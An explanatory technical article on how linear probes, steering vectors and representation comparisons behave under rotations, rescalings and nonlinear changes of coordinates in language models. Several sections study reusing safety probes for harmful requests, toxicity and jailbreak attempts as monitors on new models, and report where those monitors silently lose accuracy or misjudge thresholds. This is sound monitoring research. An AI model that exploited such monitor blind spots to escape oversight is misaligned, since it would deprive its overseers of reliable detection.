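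They then looked for the cause of the outliers by elimination. The outliers remained when the model used a normalisation step that treats all directions alike. Rotating the trained model, including its weights, barely changed its loss, which rules out rounding errors when the model runs as the cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models learned just as well, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which works one coordinate at a time because it scales the update to each weight by that weight's recent gradients.

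Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, but later experiments support this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that computes its running averages in a rotated basis, and the outliers nearly disappeared. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), rotated versions of Adam and a related algorithm also lowered kurtosis. *S2D* (2026) cites further evidence that models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent have much weaker outliers, and that removing the outliers by rotation does not hurt performance.

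Other layers depend on their axes for a more basic reason. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) randomly rotated one layer's values just before its nonlinear step in a convolutional image classifier with 92 percent accuracy. They froze the rotated layer and retrained the later ones, then did the same to further layers in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as it did when the rotated layers were replaced with untrained ones.

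This does not contradict the transformer result, because the two rotations are applied at different points in the network. In that transformer, the weights that read from the residual stream can absorb a rotation. Brown and colleagues applied theirs before a step that acts on each coordinate separately, so their rotated network computes something different. The ambiguity involves only changes of coordinates that leave the network's computation the same, so it does not include this rotation.

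Neither finding harms a linear probe. A probe reads a weighted sum, whose weights can define any direction, and a rotation-invariant fit gives the same scores wherever the unusual axes lie. If a layer's nonlinear step rules out most rotations, the probe also has to work in fewer equivalent coordinate systems. The outliers do matter for standardised probes, because standardising can shrink an extreme coordinate only while the extreme values stay on one axis. They are not evidence that individual axes represent concepts, so they give no particular reason to expect a search for single-neuron concepts to succeed.

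### Why an old probe can survive a moderate turn

Refitting a probe takes labelled examples from the new model, so reusing the old probe would be convenient. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether old probes still work, using four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors trained from it, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (training on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model). Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to detect harmful requests and applied them unchanged to the successors.

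The prompts came from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. The safe requests often use similar alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The safety direction is the mean difference between the unsafe and the safe prompts. It turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. The old probe's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

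These figures slightly understate the loss from reusing the old probe without refitting it, because the successors' safe and unsafe prompts were easier to separate. The old probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new probe trained on the successor.

Some geometry explains why the loss is so small. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, and let s be the distance between their means in units of that spread. Then

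AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the classes are round clouds and the safety direction turns away from the probe by an angle θ, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. Cosines fall slowly at first, so even a turn of 35 degrees leaves 82 percent. The table starts from an AUROC of 0.93.

| Turn | Share of separation kept | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
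| 0° | 1.00 | 0.930 |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.921 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.887 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.770 |
| 89.1° (typical random rotation, 4,096 dimensions) | 0.016 | 0.509 |

The last row differs so much because a random rotation sends w to a random direction. The squared cosines between that direction and the 4,096 axes of any coordinate system add up to 1, so its squared cosine with any given direction, including w, averages 1/4,096. The cosine is typically about 1/64 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The new direction is therefore almost always nearly perpendicular to w, and the old probe is about as accurate as guessing.

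The distilled Llama model is close to the 35-degree row. A new probe had an AUROC of 0.930 and the old one 0.897, slightly better than the predicted 0.887. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, compared with the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions that the probe does not read. The safety direction turned about as much as 38 control directions that he built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

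A good AUROC means only that the probe still ranks the prompts well. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled ones. A probe reused for monitoring may therefore need a new threshold even when it doesn't need new weights.

### Separate training runs need a fitted rotation

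Successors start from the base model's weights, so their similar coordinates are not surprising. Models trained from different random starting points have no such connection. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained on bracket sequences, and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters.

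McCann trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Each autoencoder learns a dictionary of features. Its encoder measures how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the few active ones. A dictionary from one run of the small transformer failed on the activations of the other runs, where its explained variance was below zero, worse than always predicting the average. In Pythia, the explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. McCann then used one batch of text to fit a single orthogonal map between each pair of runs. With this correction, the same dictionaries explained about 0.97 to 0.99 of the variance in the small transformer and 0.85 to 0.99 in Pythia. The fitted maps for Pythia were statistically indistinguishable from random rotations.

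The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the small transformer, the dictionaries also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so the rotation may only need to match the overall shape of the data to score high. A stricter test checks whether individual features are active on the same inputs. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after rotation, a clear improvement but far from a full match.

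McCann trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia run and found that most features had a close counterpart in the other runs even without any rotation, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. This is puzzling because if the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best matches should have cosines below about 0.2. McCann attributes the mismatch to the encoders, but the decoders should rotate too. The dictionaries may have started from the same initial values and changed little during training, which would explain the close matches.

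McCann moved steering vectors between runs of the small transformer without converting them. The runs shared fixed input and output weights, and the moved vectors behaved in three ways.

- A vector that shifts the model's count of open brackets had almost the same effect in other runs, apparently because the shared output weights fix its direction.
- A vector that suppresses the model's signal for an invalid sequence needed about four times the strength.
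- A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets had a larger effect in the other runs than in its own. At low strength it did nothing in its own run but reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others.

McCann calls the last case "inverted", by which he means a larger effect, not a reversed one. In Pythia, where the runs shared no weights, all three vectors that McCann tested were inverted, changing the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as in their own run. These ratios measure the size of the change, not whether the model moved towards the intended behaviour. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first, but the Pythia experiment tested only unrotated ones, and both models are tiny by current standards.

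Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran the missing test on larger models, up to about 13 billion parameters. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 pairings of models from different families, they fitted one rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. When the models had different widths, they restricted the rotation to a shared subspace. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and a good conversion should reproduce such side effects. The side effects of the rotated vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors in the middle layers, and 0.72 in the late layers. Rotations fitted to mismatched words gave no positive correlation.

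Conversion also works fairly well in smaller tests. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), an orthogonal map was the best of several ways to carry steering vectors into a Llama model, though the converted vectors scored 5.6 points below the model's own on a measure of faithfulness. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and converted with a fitted linear map was about as accurate on a model twice the size as a probe trained on that model.

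An unrestricted linear map converts slightly better than a rotation. Murphy and Brostow's best such map reached correlations of 0.85 and 0.78, and the rotation recovered about 92 percent of that performance. When they also adjusted for how widely each model's vectors spread in different directions, the rotation reached 0.84 and 0.77. Most of the rotation's shortfall between these models therefore comes from differences in scale along particular directions.

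## Rescaling and other invertible linear maps: the readout exists but may be harder to find

Any invertible matrix A amounts to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the coordinate axes, then another rotation or reflection. Many fitting procedures adapt to rotations automatically, so the new difficulty comes from the stretch. An exact equivalent of the original probe w still exists, because the converted probe A⁻ᵀw gives every input the same score as before. But it may be harder to learn, because many fitting procedures rely on lengths and angles, and stretching changes both.

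### How a stretch misleads the difference of means

Suppose a representation has two coordinates and a concept splits the inputs into two equally common classes. Coordinate 1 has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Coordinate 2 has class means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Within each class, the coordinates are independent Gaussians. Almost all the information about the class is in coordinate 1, where the class means are 4 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.2 in coordinate 2.

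A difference-of-means probe uses the mean difference δ = (2, 0.2) as its weights. The two classes' average scores differ by 2² + 0.2² = 4.04, and the variance within each class is 2²·0.5² + 0.2²·1² = 1.04. The separation is s = 4.04/√1.04 = 3.96 standard deviations, so the AUROC, Φ(s/√2), is 0.997.

Stretching coordinate 2 tenfold gives it class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 10. It is no more informative than before, but δ becomes (2, 2), so the probe weights both coordinates equally. The two classes' average scores differ by 8, and the variance is 4·0.25 + 4·100 = 401, so s falls to 0.40 and the AUROC to 0.61.

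When the coordinates are independent, the Fisher discriminant (the direction that linear discriminant analysis computes) weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance. Its weights are (2/0.25, 0.2/1) = (8, 0.2) before the stretch and (2/0.25, 2/100) = (8, 0.02) after it. The weight on coordinate 2 shrinks tenfold, as the conversion rule requires, and the AUROC stays at 0.998.

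| Fitting procedure | Weight on coordinate 2 relative to coordinate 1: before | After | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.61 |
| First principal component | 0.36 | 100 | 0.991 | 0.56 |
| Discriminant with a length penalty | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.997 | 0.93 |
| Discriminant | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Only the plain discriminant divides the relative weight by ten, as a correct conversion requires. The first principal component is the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most, so after the stretch it points almost entirely along coordinate 2. The penalised discriminant adds 10 to each variance before dividing, which has the same effect as penalising the squared length of the weights in a least-squares fit.

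### Which procedures adapt to stretching

The discriminant adapts to every invertible linear map, not only to stretches along the axes. Its weights are Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Since Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and δ becomes Aδ, the weights become A⁻ᵀ(Σ⁻¹δ), which matches the conversion rule for probes. Logistic regression without a penalty also adapts. Its loss depends on the weights only through the scores, which conversion doesn't change, so if the loss has a single minimum, the converted probe is the new minimum.

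This argument fails under a length penalty because A⁻ᵀw and w usually have different lengths. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which maps preserve them. Every affine map preserves ranks and spans. Only rotations, shifts and uniform scaling preserve cosines, angles and leading principal components, and uniform scaling changes norms and distances.

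The strength of the penalty determines how much a stretch matters. A very strong penalty keeps the logistic regression weights close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along the mean difference, so the fit resembles a difference-of-means probe. As the penalty weakens, the fit approaches unpenalised logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that unpenalised logistic regression gives the same direction as the discriminant if data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

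The difference of means follows the rule for steering vectors, Aδ, which makes it fail as a probe but is an advantage when steering. Marks and Tegmark computed the difference of means and logistic regression weights from true and false statements about cities, then added each direction to the representations of statements about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would produce the same score, on that direction's own probe, as the average true statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means moved the model's true-or-false outputs for false statements 77 percent of the way to its outputs for true ones. The logistic regression weights moved them only 13 percent, although both directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the figures were 58 and 55 percent, so the advantage was much smaller.

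Rescaling the data first can protect other procedures. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation undoes a stretch along the axes, and it restores the difference-of-means probe in the example to 0.997, but it doesn't undo stretches in other directions. Whitening undoes those too. It multiplies the representations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in all directions. The whitened data from before and after any invertible linear map differ only by an orthogonal map, so whitening followed by a rotation-invariant fit gives the same predictions in every linear coordinate system.

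### Limited data, noise and nearly singular maps

These guarantees require more examples than coordinates. Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset has 1,496 statements and their Spanish dataset has 354, while even the smallest LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 coordinates. With so few examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Unpenalised logistic regression also has no unique answer, because many probes separate the training examples perfectly. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which depends on distances and therefore on the stretch.

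A better procedure cannot solve this problem. Suppose a procedure's predictions are unaffected by every invertible linear map, and the training examples and a new input are linearly independent. Some invertible map sends the training examples, in order, to unit vectors along the first coordinate axes, and the new input to the unit vector along the next axis. The procedure must make the same prediction after this map as before it. But the mapped data are the same for every such new input, so the procedure gives all of these inputs the same prediction.

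Yao and colleagues cite a related 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues. When there are no more inputs than coordinates, a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps generally cannot distinguish any two representations. So a probe fitted to few examples needs some assumption about lengths. Penalising squared weights favours concepts that lie along directions in which the representation varies widely. This may be a sensible assumption for a trained network, but arbitrarily stretching the coordinates can make it false.

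Noise can make a readout useless even with unlimited data. Suppose we shrink coordinate 1 a thousandfold instead of stretching coordinate 2. A probe gives the same scores as before if its weight on coordinate 1 is a thousand times larger. But if we then add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, the larger weight also amplifies the noise, and the AUROC of the best linear probe falls from 0.998 to 0.58.

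Rounding causes a similar problem when a map is nearly singular, meaning it almost flattens some direction. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). It sends (3, 1) to (4, 4.001), and the formula h₂ = 1000(h′₂ − h′₁) recovers the second coordinate exactly. But a computer that keeps only three significant digits stores both new coordinates as 4.00, and the formula then gives 0 instead of 1.

Near-singularity also weakens the theoretical link between separately trained networks. Lee and Kondor prove that if the output scores of two networks differ by a root-mean-square distance of at most ε, some linear map aligns their final-layer representations with an error of at most ε/σ. Here σ is the smallest factor by which the second network's output matrix stretches any direction. If ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.01, the bound is 10. The outputs therefore only weakly constrain the representations along directions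 that barely affect the outputs, and a concept that the network represents but does not express could lie along such a direction.

### The causal inner product

Lengths and angles are defined by an inner product, such as the dot product. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product stays the same under every invertible linear map. Doubling every vector quadruples every inner product, so only a value of zero could stay the same. A coordinate-independent angle must therefore be defined using something that changes with the coordinates, such as the covariance of the data or the network's weights.

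Attention heads use key vectors to find relevant tokens. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, uses the cosines between these vectors to decide which stored tokens to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that changing a head's internal coordinates can change these cosines without changing the model's outputs, so two equivalent copies of a model may discard different tokens. They suggest measuring how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced another, which gives the same result in both copies.

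Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product that reflects meaning. They work with the final layer of a language model, where the probability of a word y with output vector γ(y) is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)). Converting h to new coordinates, and the output vectors to match, leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product between output vectors over any other inner product.

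Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") point the same way, that shared direction g represents the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A *causal inner product* makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

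Such an inner product also connects probes with steering vectors. The direction g works as a probe because h·g indicates whether "queen" or "king" is the more likely next word. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, the causal inner product converts g into a steering vector that changes the target concept without changing the concepts separable from it.

To compute one, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across a randomly chosen word of the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves one free parameter per coordinate, and they have no principle for setting these parameters. Their simplest choice gives

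⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = g₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g₂,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. When the coordinates change, Cov(γ) changes to compensate, so the value stays the same. The steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹g, which becomes A Cov(γ)⁻¹g, as it should.

The causal inner product is not the only coordinate-independent way to turn a probe into a steering vector. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the representations, as Sadeghi and Becker's analysis suggests, also gives a vector that changes with the coordinates as a steering vector should, but it is generally a different vector. The case for the causal inner product therefore depends on its assumptions about meaning and on how well it works.

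Park and colleagues found a consistent direction for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. After the words "Long live the", adding a strong enough steering vector for gender made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, though less consistently, but it failed in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the LLaMA-2 result may arise because gradient descent can favour nearly perpendicular directions for independent concepts, even though the training objective does not require them.

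The near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same whitening to concepts that should not be perpendicular. Words for joy had values scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although opposites should have negative values. Random categories with members such as "toaster" and "penguin" were also nearly perpendicular, and so were concepts in an untrained output matrix. Much of this happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

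This matters for later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. The steering results do not rely on that inference, so the criticism does not affect them. But the method applies only to the final layer and to concepts that pairs of single words can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness does not correspond to specific pairs of words. The causal inner product therefore does not directly help with truthfulness, the concept that matters most for eliciting latent knowledge.

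### Comparing probes through the covariance of the data

A less ambitious approach takes the inner product from the inputs on which someone uses the probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and several kinds of lying, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared two probes with weights u and w by a weighted cosine,

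uᵀΣw / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(wᵀΣw)),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of all the representations in the test data. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine. A linear change of coordinates does not affect the numerator,

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw) = uᵀA⁻¹AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = uᵀΣw,

and the same calculation covers both factors in the denominator. The weighted cosine is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and converted probes give the same scores.

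For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues tested a probe trained on one dataset on the other, and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the test dataset. The weighted cosine predicted the AUROC across datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were close to zero, even where transfer was excellent. For example, a probe trained on statements that are true by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

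Ying and colleagues think the ordinary cosine fails because the representations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Weights in the remaining directions hardly affect the scores but still count fully in the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of distribution, R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

They leave open why the relationship is so close to a straight line, but a Gaussian model explains much of it. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have equal covariances, and the probe trained on the test data is the discriminant, with an AUROC of 0.998. The other probe then has an AUROC of 0.50, 0.63, 0.76, 0.90 or 0.998 when the weighted cosine is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, respectively. The two-coordinate example fits the same line. After the stretch, the newly fitted difference-of-means and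 discriminant probes have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 but a weighted cosine of only 0.22.

So an ordinary cosine near zero between two truth probes is poor evidence that a model has two separate notions of truth. The weighted cosine is better for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because it requires a probe trained on the test dataset, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure the AUROC directly.

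### Moving safety probes between models

A company that switches to a new model might want to keep its safety probes without labelling new examples. Lee and Kondor tested a three-step method for doing this with 11 probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B. The probes covered toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), sentiment and various kinds of harmful content.

1. Stack the weights of the 11 probes into a matrix and keep only the directions that at least one of the probes can read. Two representations that get the same score from every probe then count as the same.
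2. Run the old and the new model on the same unlabelled texts, and use ridge regression, which is least squares with a length penalty, to align their activations in these directions.
3. Apply the old probes to the new model through this alignment.

The table gives the AUROCs on labelled examples that the alignment did not use. The last column is a control with a randomly initialised model.

| Concept | Qwen 7B (source) | Qwen 3B | Qwen 14B | Mistral 7B | Random model |
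|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the new model. The clear exception was the jailbreaking probe, which was almost perfect on the source model and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on two other Qwen models, but only 0.669 on Mistral, far too low for a safety monitor. A company could easily miss this failure without labels from Mistral. The result for harmful content is also weaker than it looks, because even a random model reached 0.632.

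Lee and Kondor also had the new model write eight answers to each prompt and used the transferred probes to pick one. This lowered the share of harmful requests that received a substantive answer from 39.5 to 19.8 percent on Qwen 3B and from 73.8 to 58.4 percent on Mistral. For harmless requests, 5 to 6 percent of the chosen answers were refusals.

Transfer is less trustworthy for a concept that the original probes do not cover. Lee and Kondor measure coverage by the share of a new probe's direction that lies within the span of the original probes' weights. This share was only 0.014 for a privacy-violation probe that was trained on the source model but left out of the original set. The probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 through the restricted alignment, but 0.929 through an ordinary linear map between the full representations.

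They count such cases as "silent failures" of the full map if coverage is below 0.05 and the AUROC is at least 0.75 on all three target models they tested. This applied to 5 of 21 concepts with the full set of probes and to 8 of 21 with only five probes. The name is misleading because the full map transferred these probes successfully, although there was no reason to expect success before checking the labels. Low coverage is best read as a reason to collect labels, not as a prediction that the transfer will fail.

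A varied set of probes gives a better alignment than a larger set of similar ones. Lee and Kondor prove that the alignment error is at most the mismatch between the two models' probe scores, divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of the probes' weight matrix. Two nearly identical probes make that value tiny, which makes the bound larger, while adding almost no coverage.

The coverage measure has its own weakness because it depends on the coordinates. An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves whether a probe lies exactly within the span of the others, but it can change the share that lies within it, which depends on angles. Stretching the source model's representation could therefore move a concept across the 0.05 threshold without changing any probe's scores.

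## Nonlinear changes of coordinates: when a linear readout is lost

After an affine change of coordinates, some linear probe always gives the old scores, even if a fitting procedure fails to find it. A nonlinear change can eliminate every such probe, and it can also make a concept linearly readable that wasn't before. The mildest nonlinear changes distort the scale of each coordinate without mixing the coordinates.

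### Warping each coordinate separately

A componentwise warp replaces each coordinate zᵢ with gᵢ(zᵢ), where gᵢ is an increasing function that may differ between coordinates. Nonlinear ICA leaves this ambiguity even when it succeeds, and Li and colleagues call this level of recovery component-wise identifiability. Someone who has used nonlinear ICA to recover an object's size still doesn't know whether the coordinate measures the size or its cube.

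A threshold on one coordinate can still be read linearly after every warp, because z₁ > t exactly when g₁(z₁) > g₁(t). The probe's weights stay the same, and only its constant has to change. Even with the old constant, the probe ranks the inputs in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) lists a weaker guarantee, which it credits to Hyvärinen and Morioka, where a matrix also mixes the coordinates after the warp. If the matrix is invertible, the threshold is still linearly readable, but the probe's weights must be converted too.

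Reading a coordinate's value is harder than reading whether it exceeds a threshold. If z₁ is standard Gaussian and the warp cubes it, z₁ and z₁³ have covariance 3, and z₁³ has variance 15. The best linear prediction of z₁ from z₁³ therefore has an R² of 3²/15 = 0.6, down from 1 before the warp.

A readout that adds coordinates may not survive at all. Take the concept "z₁ + z₂ > 1" and cube both coordinates.

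1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are negative examples, since their coordinates add up to 0.9. Cubing moves them to (0.729, 0) and (0, 0.729).
2. The midpoint of the new positions is (0.3645, 0.3645). This is the image of (0.714, 0.714), whose coordinates add up to 1.43, so it is a positive example.
3. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. If both ends score below the threshold, so does the midpoint.

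No line can therefore separate the classes in the new coordinates. In this example, if the inputs are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, a probe that weights the new coordinates equally and uses the best threshold still classifies about 88 percent of them correctly. Larger values of z₁ and z₂ still favour the positive class after an increasing warp.

Steering vectors have a similar problem. Suppose a steering vector adds 0.5 to z₁. The cubed coordinate then has to move from 0 to 0.125 for an input at z₁ = 0, but from 0.125 to 1 for an input at z₁ = 0.5. The vector needed in the new coordinates therefore depends on the starting point. For very small steps, the conversion rules still hold if we replace the matrix A with the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's partial derivatives, but the Jacobian varies from input to input.

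Additive probes can withstand warping of individual coordinates. An additive probe fits a separate curve to each coordinate and adds the results, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …, so each curve can absorb the warp of its own coordinate. But additive probes do not withstand rotation. A 45-degree rotation turns z₁² into half of (z′₁ + z′₂)², which contains the product z′₁z′₂, and no sum of separate curves can equal that. Linear probes withstand rotation but not warping, so which family is safer depends on which changes of coordinates we expect.

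### Disentangled and linearly readable are different guarantees

Disentanglement and linear readability do not imply each other. The cubed coordinates are perfectly disentangled, since each depends on one factor, but a linear probe cannot detect whether the factors add up to more than 1. If we instead rotate the original coordinates by 45 degrees, a linear probe can recover both factors and their sum, but neither coordinate corresponds to a single factor.

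*DCI-ES* (2022) connects this distinction to identifiability through four scores. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate reflects only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor appears in only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how well the representation determines the factors. Explicitness measures how easily predictors can use this information, based on how quickly their loss approaches its minimum as their capacity increases. The table lists what remains undetermined when a representation has perfect scores.

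| Perfect scores | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness | The order of the coordinates and a separate warp of each |
| Informativeness, explicitness | An invertible linear map |
| All four | The order and signs of the coordinates |

The guarantee in the middle row is the useful one for someone who only wants to fit linear probes. Achieving the guarantee in the top row means solving a famously hard problem, yet a linear probe may still be unable to recover some simple combinations of the factors.

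### Maps that mix the coordinates

More general maps can make a linear readout impossible. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. If we replace (a, b) with (a, ab), no linear probe can recover b from the new coordinates.

| Old coordinates (a, b) | New coordinates (a, ab) | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
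| (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The map loses no information, because multiplying the new coordinates gives a · ab = b. But b is now a product of the coordinates, and each of its two values occupies a pair of opposite corners of a square. A line can put at most three of the four points on the correct side, and every linear probe ranks the points no better than chance. Reversing the signs of both new coordinates swaps the two points where b = 1, swaps the two points where b = −1, and reverses the sign of w·h′. The scores within each class are therefore symmetric around zero, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights w.

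The map is its own inverse, since applying it twice gives (a, a · ab) = (a, b). No linear probe can read the product ab from a network that stores a and b, but the same map turns that product into a coordinate. The four inputs can be split into equal halves in three ways (by a, by b or by ab), and a square layout always makes exactly two of them linearly readable. A wider network can make all three readable by storing a, b and ab in three coordinates.

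The formula (a, ab) is not invertible on the whole plane, because it sends every point with a = 0 to the origin. But a smooth invertible map of the plane can move the four points in the same way. One such map rotates everything within distance 1 of (−1, 0) by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at distance 2. This swaps (−1, 1) with (−1, −1) and leaves the other two points in place.

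In two or more dimensions, maps like this can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. So any labelling of finitely many distinct representations is linearly readable in some smooth coordinates. If both labels occur, the labelling is not linearly readable in other smooth coordinates, for example those that place a positive point exactly halfway between two negative ones.

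### Measuring information that a probe can use

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable carries about another, stays the same when an invertible map removes a linear readout. It depends only on what a reader with unlimited computing power could work out, and such a reader can undo any invertible map. The representation therefore carries one bit about b in both coordinate systems.

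*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limited computation. One example is intercepted messages encrypted with a known public key. They have the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to any realistic reader.

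Their definition starts from a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes a representation h and returns a probability for every possible value of Y, the quantity of interest. The family must include predictors that ignore h. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average log loss that any member achieves,

H_𝒱(Y | h) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[h](Y)],

and H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the lowest loss without access to h. The usable information is the difference,

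I_𝒱(h → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | h).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is R² times the variance of Y, up to a constant factor. A linear probe's R² is therefore already a measure of usable information.

For the four-point example, let 𝒱 be the family of logistic regressions. In the old coordinates, the loss approaches zero as the weight on b grows, so the usable information about b is one bit. In the new coordinates, the best logistic regression has zero weights and gives both values of b a probability of one half. Its loss is one bit, the same as without h, so the usable information is zero.

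| Information, in bits | In coordinates (a, b) | In coordinates (a, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| About b, mutual information | 1 | 1 |
| About b, usable by linear probes | 1 | 0 |
| About b, usable by quadratic probes | 1 | 1 |
| About ab, mutual information | 1 | 1 |
| About ab, usable by linear probes | 0 | 1 |
| About ab, usable by quadratic probes | 1 | 1 |

Processing cannot increase mutual information (the data processing inequality), but it can increase usable information, as when someone decrypts a message or an early layer of a network turns pixels into edges. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes that description because processing only makes existing information easier to use and creates none. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality was proved only for mutual information.

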